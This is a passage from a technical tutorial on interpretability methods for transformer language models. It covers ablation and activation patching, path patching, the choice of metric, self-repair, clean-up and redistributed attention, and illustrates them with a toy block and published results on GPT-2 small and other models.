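Removing head A therefore raises $D$ from 0.525 to 1.372, even though the head's direct contribution was +0.263. The effect depends on which parts of the model we let change in response. If we freeze the neurons and the final scale, $D$ falls by 0.263. If we let the neurons change but hold the scale at 3.808, $D$ stays the same, because the second coordinate of the output is still 2. If we let both change, $D$ rises by 0.847.

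### What to put in the component's place

Setting an output to zero is only one way to ablate a component. The common replacements correspond to different counterfactual questions:

| Ablation | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | What if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean | its average write over a set of prompts | What if it wrote only what is typical for these prompts? |
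| Resample | its write on a random prompt | What if it responded to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | its write on a matched prompt | What if, for this component alone, one feature of the prompt were different? |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | How well could the model do without information from this component? |

Suppose head A writes $(2,1)$ on half of the comparison prompts and $(0,1)$ on the other half. Mean ablation then replaces its write with $(1,1)$, which makes the output $(3,3)$ and $D$ exactly 1. Resample ablation gives a $D$ of 0.525 half of the time and 1.372 the other half, averaging 0.949. The measured effect of the same head on the same prompt is 0.847 with zero ablation, 0.475 with mean ablation and 0.423 with resample ablation.

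Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of bias. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This average keeps information about the grammar and the fact that the head is handling a name, but removes information about which name was right and whether one was repeated. Averaging over ordinary Mary and John prompts would have kept the information about repetition, since all of those prompts repeat a name.

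In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson distinguish two ways that a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. If a head normally copies "Mary" to the output and we substitute its write from a prompt about Alice, the model loses its evidence for "Mary" and also gains evidence for "Alice". To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the best constant replacement:

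$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component's write fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss, since the loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of constants, and none of those beats $a^*$. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must then come from spoofing. (The set of prompts has to be varied. With only one prompt, the best constant is the original write and the effect is always zero.)

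On Mary and John prompts in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, these simpler methods mostly measure disruption. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling. But counterfactual ablation isn't a perfect standard, because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and its activations can still carry useful information.

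The loss in optimal ablation measures any change from the original prediction, so it doesn't show whether the component made the right answer more or less likely. A component that writes the same large vector on every prompt gets a score of zero, as it does under mean ablation. That is reasonable if we care about the information a component carries, but the model may still need that vector.

### Patching between matched prompts

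Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a specific second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it over zero or mean ablation in most situations because the researcher can change one feature of the text and keep the rest. For the running example, a suitable second prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". It has the same grammar and the same 14 positions, but the right answer is now "John". A head that detects that a name should come next will write much the same vector on both prompts, so swapping its output has almost no effect.

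This means that a patching experiment can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names, which for our prompt come out as follows:

| Names, in order | What differs from "Mary, John, John" |
|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | which name is right, and its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | which name is right, but not its position |
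| Mary, John, Alice | whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | all the names, and whether one is repeated |

How the prompt is changed can determine which heads an experiment detects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored one head of GPT-2 small at a time and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads. When they changed the second mention of the subject to the other name in the prompt, they detected only one of the three "name movers", the heads that copy the right name to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with nearly every variant of the method.

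Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word. On factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", patching the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a peak two to five times lower with swapped words. On Mary and John prompts, the name movers normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, and after a swap they shifted it to the name that was now correct. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers recovered 104% of the lost logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise.

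These results suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism under study as well as hiding the name. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise did.

### Restoring and corrupting

A patch can go in either direction. To test whether an activation is sufficient, we run the model on the changed prompt and restore that activation from the original run. To test whether it is necessary, we run the original prompt and insert the activation from the changed run. (Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising.) For restoration, researchers usually report the fraction of the gap that the patch closes:

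$$R=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{changed}}}.$$

If $D$ is 3.5 on the original prompt, −3.5 on the changed one and −1.4 after the patch, $R$ is $2.1/7=0.3$.

Corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with simple logic gates. If the output needs both component A and component B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If A or B is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who used only one of these tests would miss both components in one of the two cases.

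Restoration also favours late components. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then reads the combination and promotes "Prize". Corrupting either component breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron is enough to repair it, but restoring the head is not, because the neuron's recorded activation already includes the head's contribution. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that a component that looks critical may only gather or amplify what earlier components computed.

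Whether an activation is sufficient or necessary depends on the rest of the run, and neither property implies the other. An activation is sufficient if it restores the original output when everything upstream and alongside it comes from the changed prompt. It is necessary if replacing it disrupts that output even when everything else comes from the original prompt.

### Path patching

Swapping a head's output changes the input of every later component. Path patching limits the change to one route, from a sender to a receiver. Wang and colleagues introduced the version below:

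1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output from the other prompt, keep all other heads frozen, and record what the receiver would compute.
3. Run the original prompt again, insert only that recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it respond.

If the receiver is the logits, the second step already gives the answer. In the toy block, head A can affect the output directly, through neuron 1, or through neuron 2. We can set its write to zero along one route at a time to see how the routes differ.

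| Route cut | Output | $D$, final scale frozen | $D$, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Head A to output | (3, 1) | 0.263 | 0.447 |
| Head A to neuron 1 | (3, 4) | 1.050 | 1.131 |
| Head A to neuron 2 | (4.5, 1) | 0.263 | 0.307 |
| All three | (0.5, 2) | 0.525 | 1.372 |

With the scale frozen, the three separate changes equal head A's scores from the frozen trace with their signs reversed. They sum to zero, and cutting all three routes together also leaves $D$ unchanged. With the scale recomputed, the separate changes sum to 0.310, but cutting all three routes together raises $D$ by 0.847. Path effects are therefore additive here only if the scale is frozen, and in a real model with curved activation functions they may not be additive even then.

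Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer. They first took the logits as the receiver and used three unrelated names in the second prompt. Only a few late heads had much effect on $D$. Patching three of them, the name movers, lowered $D$ sharply, and patching two others raised it. They then took the name movers' queries as the receivers and found the four heads that suppress the repeated name.

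Path patching can also distinguish cases that ordinary patching cannot. Suppose heads A and B both affect the output, and B is a later head that reads what A wrote. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B strengthens or offsets its signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, whereas cutting the direct route from A to the output changes the answer only in the second. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the technique into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most standard technique in the field, but adds that on its own it only identifies important heads, so working out what those heads do requires other evidence.

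### Choosing a metric

Removing head A from the toy block lowers the logit of "Mary" from 4.99 to 3.77, but it lowers the logit of "John" further, from 4.46 to 2.40, so the logit difference rises. If the vocabulary also has the third token from earlier, with the vector $(0,0)$, the probability of "Mary" rises from 63% to 78%. Head A therefore appears to support the right answer when judged by the logit of "Mary" alone, but to work against it when judged by the logit difference or the probability.

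Zhang and Nanda found similar disagreements in real models. An influential earlier study had proposed that models recall a fact at the last token of its subject. Zhang and Nanda swapped words in prompts to GPT-2 XL, then restored feed-forward outputs at either that token or the subject's middle tokens. Restoring them at the last token had 4.33 times the effect when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

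Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that oppose the right answer. On Mary and John prompts with a swapped name, the name that was right before the swap had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027. One of the two heads known to push against the right name scored −0.022 and was missed, although it was detected using the logit difference. With three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005, and neither head could be detected using probability.

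Components add to logits, but the same addition can change a probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is coarser still, since it registers a component's effect only if the answer changes. They trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead when used for restoration. The model gives the other name a much higher logit on the changed prompt, so a patch that scrambles the output brings $D$ closer to zero and looks like a partial repair. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

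### Variation between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each connection between components in GPT-2 small. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. The effect on one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect on another, but averaging over prompts can still give a precise estimate of the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is 10% of the mean with 25 independent prompts and 5% with 100.

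The problem is larger when a researcher uses such scores to select a circuit, because a small change can move a connection across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues selected circuits with fast approximations related to attribution patching, whose scores often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. They drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original data, with replacement, and repeated the whole procedure on each. On average across three models and three tasks, 56% of the connections found in either of two circuits were in both. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the figure was 80%.

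Changing the settings had a bigger effect. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, two circuits for completing a year had 10 and 28 connections but shared only three, an overlap of 8.6%. Each gave the same answer as the full model about 80% of the time, so two very different circuits fitted the behaviour about equally well. On the Mary and John task, the circuits found by two methods overlapped by 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence. The circuits had only six and nine connections, and each gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained the behaviour.

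Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 80%. For individual heads and neurons, a simpler safeguard is to report each effect with its uncertainty interval, without a cut-off.

### Several components at once

Removing one component at a time can miss components that matter. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. Later heads may also compensate for a missing one. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the Mary and John task when any one feed-forward sublayer other than the first was removed, but failed completely when all eleven sublayers after the first were removed together.

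In the toy block, we can run every combination of the two heads:

| Heads present | Output | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (5, 2) | 0.525 |
| B only | (0.5, 2) | 1.372 |
| A only | (6.5, −1) | −0.215 |
| Neither | (2, −1) | −0.632 |

Removing A alone raises $D$ by 0.847, and removing B alone lowers it by 0.740. These changes sum to a rise of about 0.11, but removing both lowers $D$ by 1.158. With or without B, head A leaves the second coordinate of the output unchanged and only lengthens the vector, which shrinks $D$ towards zero. Adding A therefore works against "Mary" when $D$ is positive and in its favor when $D$ is negative.

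Zhang and Nanda measured the effect of restoring several neighbouring feed-forward sublayers together in GPT-2 XL, a common practice in studies of factual recall. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A peak from a window of layers therefore can't be assigned to the middle layer.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a component's effect over every set of other components that might be present. If $v(S)$ is the metric with only the set $S$ intact, out of $n$ components under study, then

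$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

For head A, the Shapley value averages the effect of adding it to an empty block, $-0.215+0.632=0.417$, and the effect of adding it when B is present, $0.525-1.372=-0.847$. This gives −0.215 for head A, and the same calculation gives 1.372 for head B. (These match two values in the table only by a coincidence of rounding.) The two Shapley values add up to 1.158, the full difference that the heads make together, whereas the effects from the single ablations did not. But head A's value doesn't show that its effect changes sign when B is present. Shapley values also can't distinguish redundancy from cooperation, though the full table of subsets can. If two components produce an output of 1, each gets ½ whether either one is enough or both are needed.

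The number of runs needed for a full table doubles with every component. Five heads take 32 runs per prompt, including the unaltered one, but all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about $2\times10^{43}$. Testing every pair of heads is feasible at 10,296 runs, but does not test groups of three or more. Removing components in random orders can also estimate Shapley values. This takes 144 runs per order and adds sampling error to the variation between prompts.

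Quirke silenced all 31 non-empty subsets of five selected heads for several tasks in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head accounted for most of the damage to arithmetic in Qwen, while the damage on questions about digits in Llama depended on all five. He had chosen the heads by their individual effects, so he may have missed heads whose loss another head can make up for. He also silenced random groups of heads, first 256 groups of 32 and then 1,024 groups of 8, and fitted a statistical model that assumes only a few heads matter. This recovered the main Qwen head and the top-ranked Llama head, but not all of the five-head sets.

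## Why contribution and causal effect disagree

Head A in the toy block contributes +0.263 to the logit difference, but removing it raises the difference by 0.847. Real models show similar mismatches. McGrath and colleagues measured every sublayer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and found that direct contribution and ablation effect were only weakly correlated outside the late layers. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than losing the direct contribution alone would. The researchers had expected it to do at least as much, because ablation can also disrupt later components that use the sublayer's output. At least five things can cause such a mismatch, and each needs a different follow-up test.

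### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, the rest of the model often compensates for part of the lost contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this compensation, called self-repair, as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the component's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

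Some of the repair needs no other head or neuron, because the final normalisation is enough. Suppose we subtract head A's write from the toy block's final stream and leave both neurons as they were. The stream becomes $(3,1)$, and the divisor falls from 3.808 to 2.236. With the divisor frozen, the logit difference would drop from 0.525 to 0.263. With the new divisor it drops only to 0.447, so normalisation has restored about 70% of the loss. In general, if $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation and $\Delta c$ is the change in the component's direct contribution, measured with the old divisor, then

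$$\Delta D=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)D+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta c .$$

For head A, the first term is +0.369 and the second is −0.447, which gives a net change of −0.078. The first term grows with the quantity we measure. If the correct token's logit is 15, a 2% larger ratio adds 0.3 to it, as much as a fairly important head might contribute. The same 2% adds only 0.07 to the average logit difference of 3.56 on the Mary and John prompts.

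Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in Pythia-160M. Its attention and feed-forward sublayers run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last block, and any self-repair must happen there. They looked at the 2% of tokens on which one such head contributed most. Replacing the head's write shrank the normalisation's divisor on 91% of these tokens when they used its write from random text, on 99% when they used its average write, and on all of them when they used zeros. For another head in the same block, replacing the write with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been pushing that logit up.

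Across several models, they estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution. There are two good reasons to treat this figure as a rough indication, as they do. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, which turns negative values into zero and can make noise look like repair. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

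The rest comes from later heads and neurons. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention sublayer with its output on other prompts, then recalculated the direct contribution of everything after it. When they replaced the output in layer 18, the attention sublayer in layer 20 contributed more than before, while the contributions of the other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward sublayers that normally lower the predicted token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

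The mix of compensation sources changed with depth. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of its variance, but almost all of the compensation there came from feed-forward sublayers suppressing the output less. A high self-repair figure is therefore weak evidence that the model has a spare copy of the component.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons do much of this easing off. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they ablated a late head on the tokens where it contributed most. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last feed-forward sublayer compensated for at least 10% of the head's contribution. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt. Among the tokens with the most repair in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16%, so freezing a fixed list of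 neurons wouldn't remove the problem. The amount of repair also varies, and on some tokens it exceeds the head's original contribution.

For example, removing head A directly lowers the logit difference by 0.263, but the logit difference rises by 0.847 overall, so self-repair adds 1.110, over four times the direct loss.

It isn't clear why trained models compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream acts as a draft prediction and that many components correct whatever error remains in it, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a head that contributed less when they added three times its own output to its input, as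 this hypothesis predicts. However, later components don't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that continue repeated sequences. The part of the compensation due to normalisation needs no such explanation, since it follows from the arithmetic.

Self-repair is likely if an ablation has less effect than the contribution predicts and the direct contributions of later components shift to offset the loss. To find the source of the repair, one can repeat the ablation with the final divisor frozen, then with later components frozen as well. If a few later heads account for most of the repair, ablating them together with the original head shows how much the model depends on the group.

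### Clean-up

A later component can also read an earlier component's output from the residual stream and add its negative. Direct logit attribution then gives the two components large scores of opposite sign, although their outputs mostly cancel. Ablating the earlier component has little effect, because the later one no longer adds the negative.

Elhage and colleagues had speculated that models clear space in the residual stream this way. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* documents a case in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model. To follow a head's write $v$ through the stream $x$, it uses the projection ratio

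$$\text{PR}(x,v)=\frac{x\cdot v}{\|v\|^2},$$

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing is left in its direction. For one head in the first block, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second block and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the third block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the write. When the experimenters subtracted the first head's write from the value inputs of these heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the removal did depend on that write.

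The paper then compares scores for the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples of text. For each logit the first head appeared to add, the part of the removers' output that depended on that head subtracted about 0.61, with a correlation of −0.70. This 61% is lower than the 90.7% because it measures cancellation along the token directions instead of along the head's own write.

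To show how misleading the scores can be, the paper picks tokens that happen to line up with what the head writes and builds prompts that those tokens would complete. One prompt is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's score, by which it appears to promote "bottom" over "top", stayed about the same when the head received any of 300 unrelated texts as input, whereas the scores of the strongest other heads changed sharply.

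These prompts show that the head's score doesn't depend on the cupboard sentence. A constant write that stayed in the residual stream would give the same result, so the prompts don't establish that later heads remove the write. The evidence for removal comes from the projection experiments, which cover one head in one small model, a limit stated in the paper.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in much larger models. It measures the cosine similarity between the updates of neighbouring blocks, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, the average was around −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If the two updates are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second block removes 20% of the first block's update. Blocks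 further apart didn't oppose each other on average. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one block responds to the other by scaling the first block's update up or down in the input to the second. The opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the update, the second block often wrote in the direction of the missing update, most strongly in early layers. That response would appear as self-repair in an ablation experiment, although they caution that it could have a separate cause.

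The correction is selective. They approximated each block's response as linear and looked at the directions in which the previous update was strongest. Where neighbouring blocks opposed each other, the second block tended either to cancel a direction almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. They suggest that one block produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

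These results don't show that any particular head's logit score is misleading, because they concern whole blocks and most of the opposition comes from feed-forward sublayers. The pattern was also absent in GPT-2 and Phi models, so direct scores that hold up well in GPT-2, where researchers tried out many attribution methods, may be less reliable in Llama.

Clean-up and takeover by a later component can look the same in an ablation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output $y=x+f$, where $x$ is an early write and $f$ is a later one. If $f$ is always $-x$, the output is zero with or without $x$. If $f$ is instead zero when $x$ is intact and fully replaces $x$ when $x$ is missing, the output again stays the same. Removing $x$ has zero total effect in both cases, but in an unaltered run the later component has a large negative score if it is cleaning up and a score of zero if it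 is a backup. To confirm clean-up, one can plot the projection ratio across layers, then remove the early write from the later component's input alone and check whether the opposing write disappears.

### Constant contributions

A component may write much the same vector whatever the prompt. Its contribution is then real but doesn't depend on anything in the text, so it acts like a bias. Let $\bar v$ be the component's average write over a set of comparison prompts, and let $s(\cdot)$ be the direct logit score with the scale frozen. Then

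$$s(v)=s(\bar v)+s(v-\bar v).$$

The first part is constant, and the second is specific to this prompt. Suppose, as before, that head A writes $(2,1)$ on half of the comparison prompts and $(0,1)$ on the other half. Its average write is $(1,1)$, which has the same second coordinate as its write on our prompt. Its entire direct score of 0.263 is therefore constant, and the prompt-specific part is zero.

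Even so, mean ablation of head A raises the logit difference by 0.475, because neuron 1 reads the first coordinate, which does vary. After the ablation, neuron 1 lowers the logit difference by less, which adds 0.263, and the smaller final divisor adds the remaining 0.212.

Chen and colleagues met this problem when they used UNPACK, their method for passing credit backwards through the model, to trace the Mary and John circuit. When they included first-block components of GPT-2 small in the rankings, some of the expected sources fell to lower ranks. They suspected that first-block components contribute to every prompt, whether or not the task is present. To check, they ran matched control prompts with three names, none repeated, and recorded how often each component appeared among the sources of the branch they were tracing.

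Components of the known circuit in the third to seventh blocks appeared 30–70 percentage points less often on the control prompts, and those in the eighth and ninth blocks about 15 points less often. The strongest components outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points. First-block components hardly changed, whether or not they were in the circuit. Since some components outside the circuit dropped as much as those inside it in the eighth and ninth blocks, a drop is useful evidence that a component belongs to the circuit, but not proof.

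Controls can also reveal suppression that isn't visible from a single prompt. On the Mary and John prompts, UNPACK gives the second "John" 7.3% of the positive credit for predicting "John" over "Mary", which looks like weak support. On the controls, the name in that position gets 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting one of the other names. Repeating the name therefore cancels the extra credit it would normally get from being copied, leaving no more than it would get for predicting a different name.

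Which contributions count as constant depends on the control prompts. A head that prepares the model to predict some name will write the same thing on the original and control prompts here, but not on prompts about the weather. Some tasks have no natural control. Chen and colleagues could not apply this check to completing the year in which a war ended, because they had no matched prompt without the task.

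If later components depend on a constant write, replacing it with zeros will do a lot of damage and replacing it with its average will do almost none. A large difference between the two results is a good sign of a constant contribution. It is then best to report $s(\bar v)$ and $s(v-\bar v)$ separately.

### Redistributed attention

Compensation can also happen inside a single head. Because attention weights sum to 1, reducing the weight on one token increases the weight on others. If the others carry the same information as that token, the head's output barely changes.

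*GIM* (Edin, Csordás et al., 2025) gives an example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we block attention to the first token, all the weight goes to the second, and the output is still 1. It changes only if we block both. Testing these two tokens one at a time would suggest that attention to either has no effect on the output.

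The gradient fails for the same reason. Both useful values equal the average that the head already collects, which is 1, so the queries and keys that directed attention to the two tokens get a score of zero. Any earlier components that shaped those queries and keys also get zero.

GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

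- It recalculates the attention weights after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly.
- It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, such as queries and keys, as RelP does for gated neurons.

The change of temperature is new. Suppose the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, which give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The sensitivity to the first score is then $0.495\times(1-0.991)$, or about 0.0045. With the scores halved, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the same formula gives about 0.030, which is more than six times as large but still small next to an output of almost 1. The improvement depends entirely on the third token having a different value from the other two. If all three values were 1, the sensitivity would correctly be zero at any temperature, because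 it wouldn't matter where the head attended.

Edin and colleagues checked that redistribution occurs in real models by removing the two largest attention scores separately and then together. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing both together typically had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They looked only at cases where several tokens contributed substantially, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is overall.

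They then compared GIM with other gradient-based methods on seven models and six text-classification datasets. One test removes the input tokens that a method ranks highest and measures the average relative drop in the model's output, so a larger drop is better. GIM had the best score for most combinations of model and dataset. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, GIM scored 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.65 for AttnLRP and 0.46 for gradient times activation. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, GIM scored 0.51 and AttnLRP scored 0.61.

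The results for internal components were more mixed. In Llama 3.2 1B, GIM did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late ones. Freezing the divisor and halving the gradients brought a large improvement even without changing the temperature. Changing the temperature helped further in most models but sometimes hurt in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Edin and colleagues acknowledge they can't show that the gain comes from correcting for redistribution, since the temperature affects the gradient in other ways. They also chose a temperature of 2 using two of the datasets on which they later evaluated the method.

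One defense of giving credit to redundant components uses the example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire and either shot alone would kill, both are responsible, although neither shot was necessary. On this view, a component that becomes active only after an ablation deserves no credit for the original output. This is a reasonable rule for contribution, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if we removed one of two redundant components.

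To check a head for redistribution, one can block its most attended tokens both separately and together, or freeze the attention weights and remove a single value. In the three-token example, removing the first value with frozen weights lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, a drop equal to that token's share.

### Ablations outside the model's normal range

An ablated model may contain a combination of activations that no text would produce. Later components were not trained on that combination, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works. This may partly explain why replacing activations with zeros did so much more damage in GPT-2 small than replacing them with Li and Janson's best constant.

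Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned to repair themselves. After tracing part of the repair to normalisation, they warned that other apparent repair might also be a by-product of ablation. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most, and either freezing the normalisation or altering a single path instead of a whole component. However, a write from an unrelated text is normal by itself but may not fit with the rest of the stream. Freezing later components also creates a mismatch, because they keep outputs they wouldn't have produced from the altered input.

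The clearest warning sign is an effect that changes greatly, or reverses, when we use a different replacement. We can also compare the length of the stream after the ablation with its usual range. A length well outside that range is a reason to distrust the result, though a length within it doesn't guarantee a realistic state. If the effect appears only when we replace the write with zeros, the safest conclusion is that removing the write disrupts the model, which may have nothing to do with the information the write carried.

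### Choosing the next test

In the table, "high" and "low" refer to magnitude, regardless of sign. The same pattern can have different causes, and more than one may be present.

| Contribution | Effect | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High, in the expected direction | The write acts mainly on the output | Vary the prompts and the replacement |
| High | Low | Self-repair | Freeze the final divisor, then later components |
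| High | Low | Clean-up | Follow the projection ratio, then hide the write from the suspected remover |
| High | Low with an average or matched write, sometimes high with zeros | Constant contribution | Compare the score with that on a matched control prompt |
| Low | High with several replacements | Later components use the write | Patch the paths to those components |
| Low | High only with zeros | Activations outside the normal range, or a constant write that later components need | Use average and matched replacements |
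| Low | Low | No role on this prompt, or another component does the same job | Ablate similar components together |
| Low for queries and keys | Low when blocking one token | Redistributed attention | Block several tokens together |
| High or low | Opposite to the expected direction | A change in the final divisor, or a stronger indirect effect | Freeze the divisor, then patch each path |

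## Working out what an attention head does

An ablation can show that a head matters for the Mary and John prompts without showing what the head does. To describe its function, a researcher needs to know which tokens the head attends to, what it writes when it attends to them, and whether the same description holds on other text.

A head's four matrices combine into two products that separate reading from writing. If $z_i$ is the normalised stream at position $i$ and we ignore biases, then

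$$q_i\cdot k_j=z_i^{\top}\big(W_Q^{\top}W_K\big)z_j,\qquad \text{write from }j=\alpha_{ij}\,\big(W_OW_V\big)z_j .$$

The QK matrix, $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_OW_V$, determines what it writes from there. (Rotary embeddings insert a rotation between $W_Q^{\top}$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens.)

### A procedure for a single head

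1. Record where the head attends on a broad sample of text, and report its attention to the first token separately. Many heads put much of their weight there whatever the text, a habit known as an attention sink. If a head gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.15 to the previous one, its average pattern looks uninformative, yet 75% of the remaining attention goes to the previous token.

2. Find out what the head writes. The matrix $W_UW_OW_VW_E$, where $W_E$ holds the embeddings and $W_U$ the unembedding vectors, has an entry for every pair of tokens. It shows how far the head would raise the logit of one token if it attended only to the other, apart from the final normalisation. In GPT-2 small, researchers usually replace the raw embedding with its value after the first feed-forward sublayer. The result then needs checking on real prompts, because by the middle of the model a position holds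 information about more than its own token.

3. Find out what sets the head's queries and keys. An earlier head can change a later head's queries, keys or values, and Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, uses the standard names for these three cases: Q-, K- and V-composition. Path patching into one of the three inputs at a time distinguishes them.

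4. Find out which components read the head's output, by patching the paths from the head to the logits, to later heads and to later neurons.

5. Vary the input. Change one property at a time, such as a name or its position, then try random tokens and unrelated text. A description that holds only on the original prompts describes the head's part in one task.

### What attention weights leave out

How much a head writes from a token depends on both the attention weight and the length of the OV output at that token. Attention patterns are easy to plot and often look meaningful, but they show only the weights, and Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT that a large weight on a short vector contributes little. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, where the OV output has length 0.2, and 0.1 to "Mary", where it has length 5. The two writes have lengths 0.18 and 0.5, so the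 head writes more from "Mary" despite attending to it less.

The studies that Kadem and Zheng review found that attention is also a poor guide to a head's importance. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important when researchers removed them, while heads that attended to rare words mattered more despite lower average attention.

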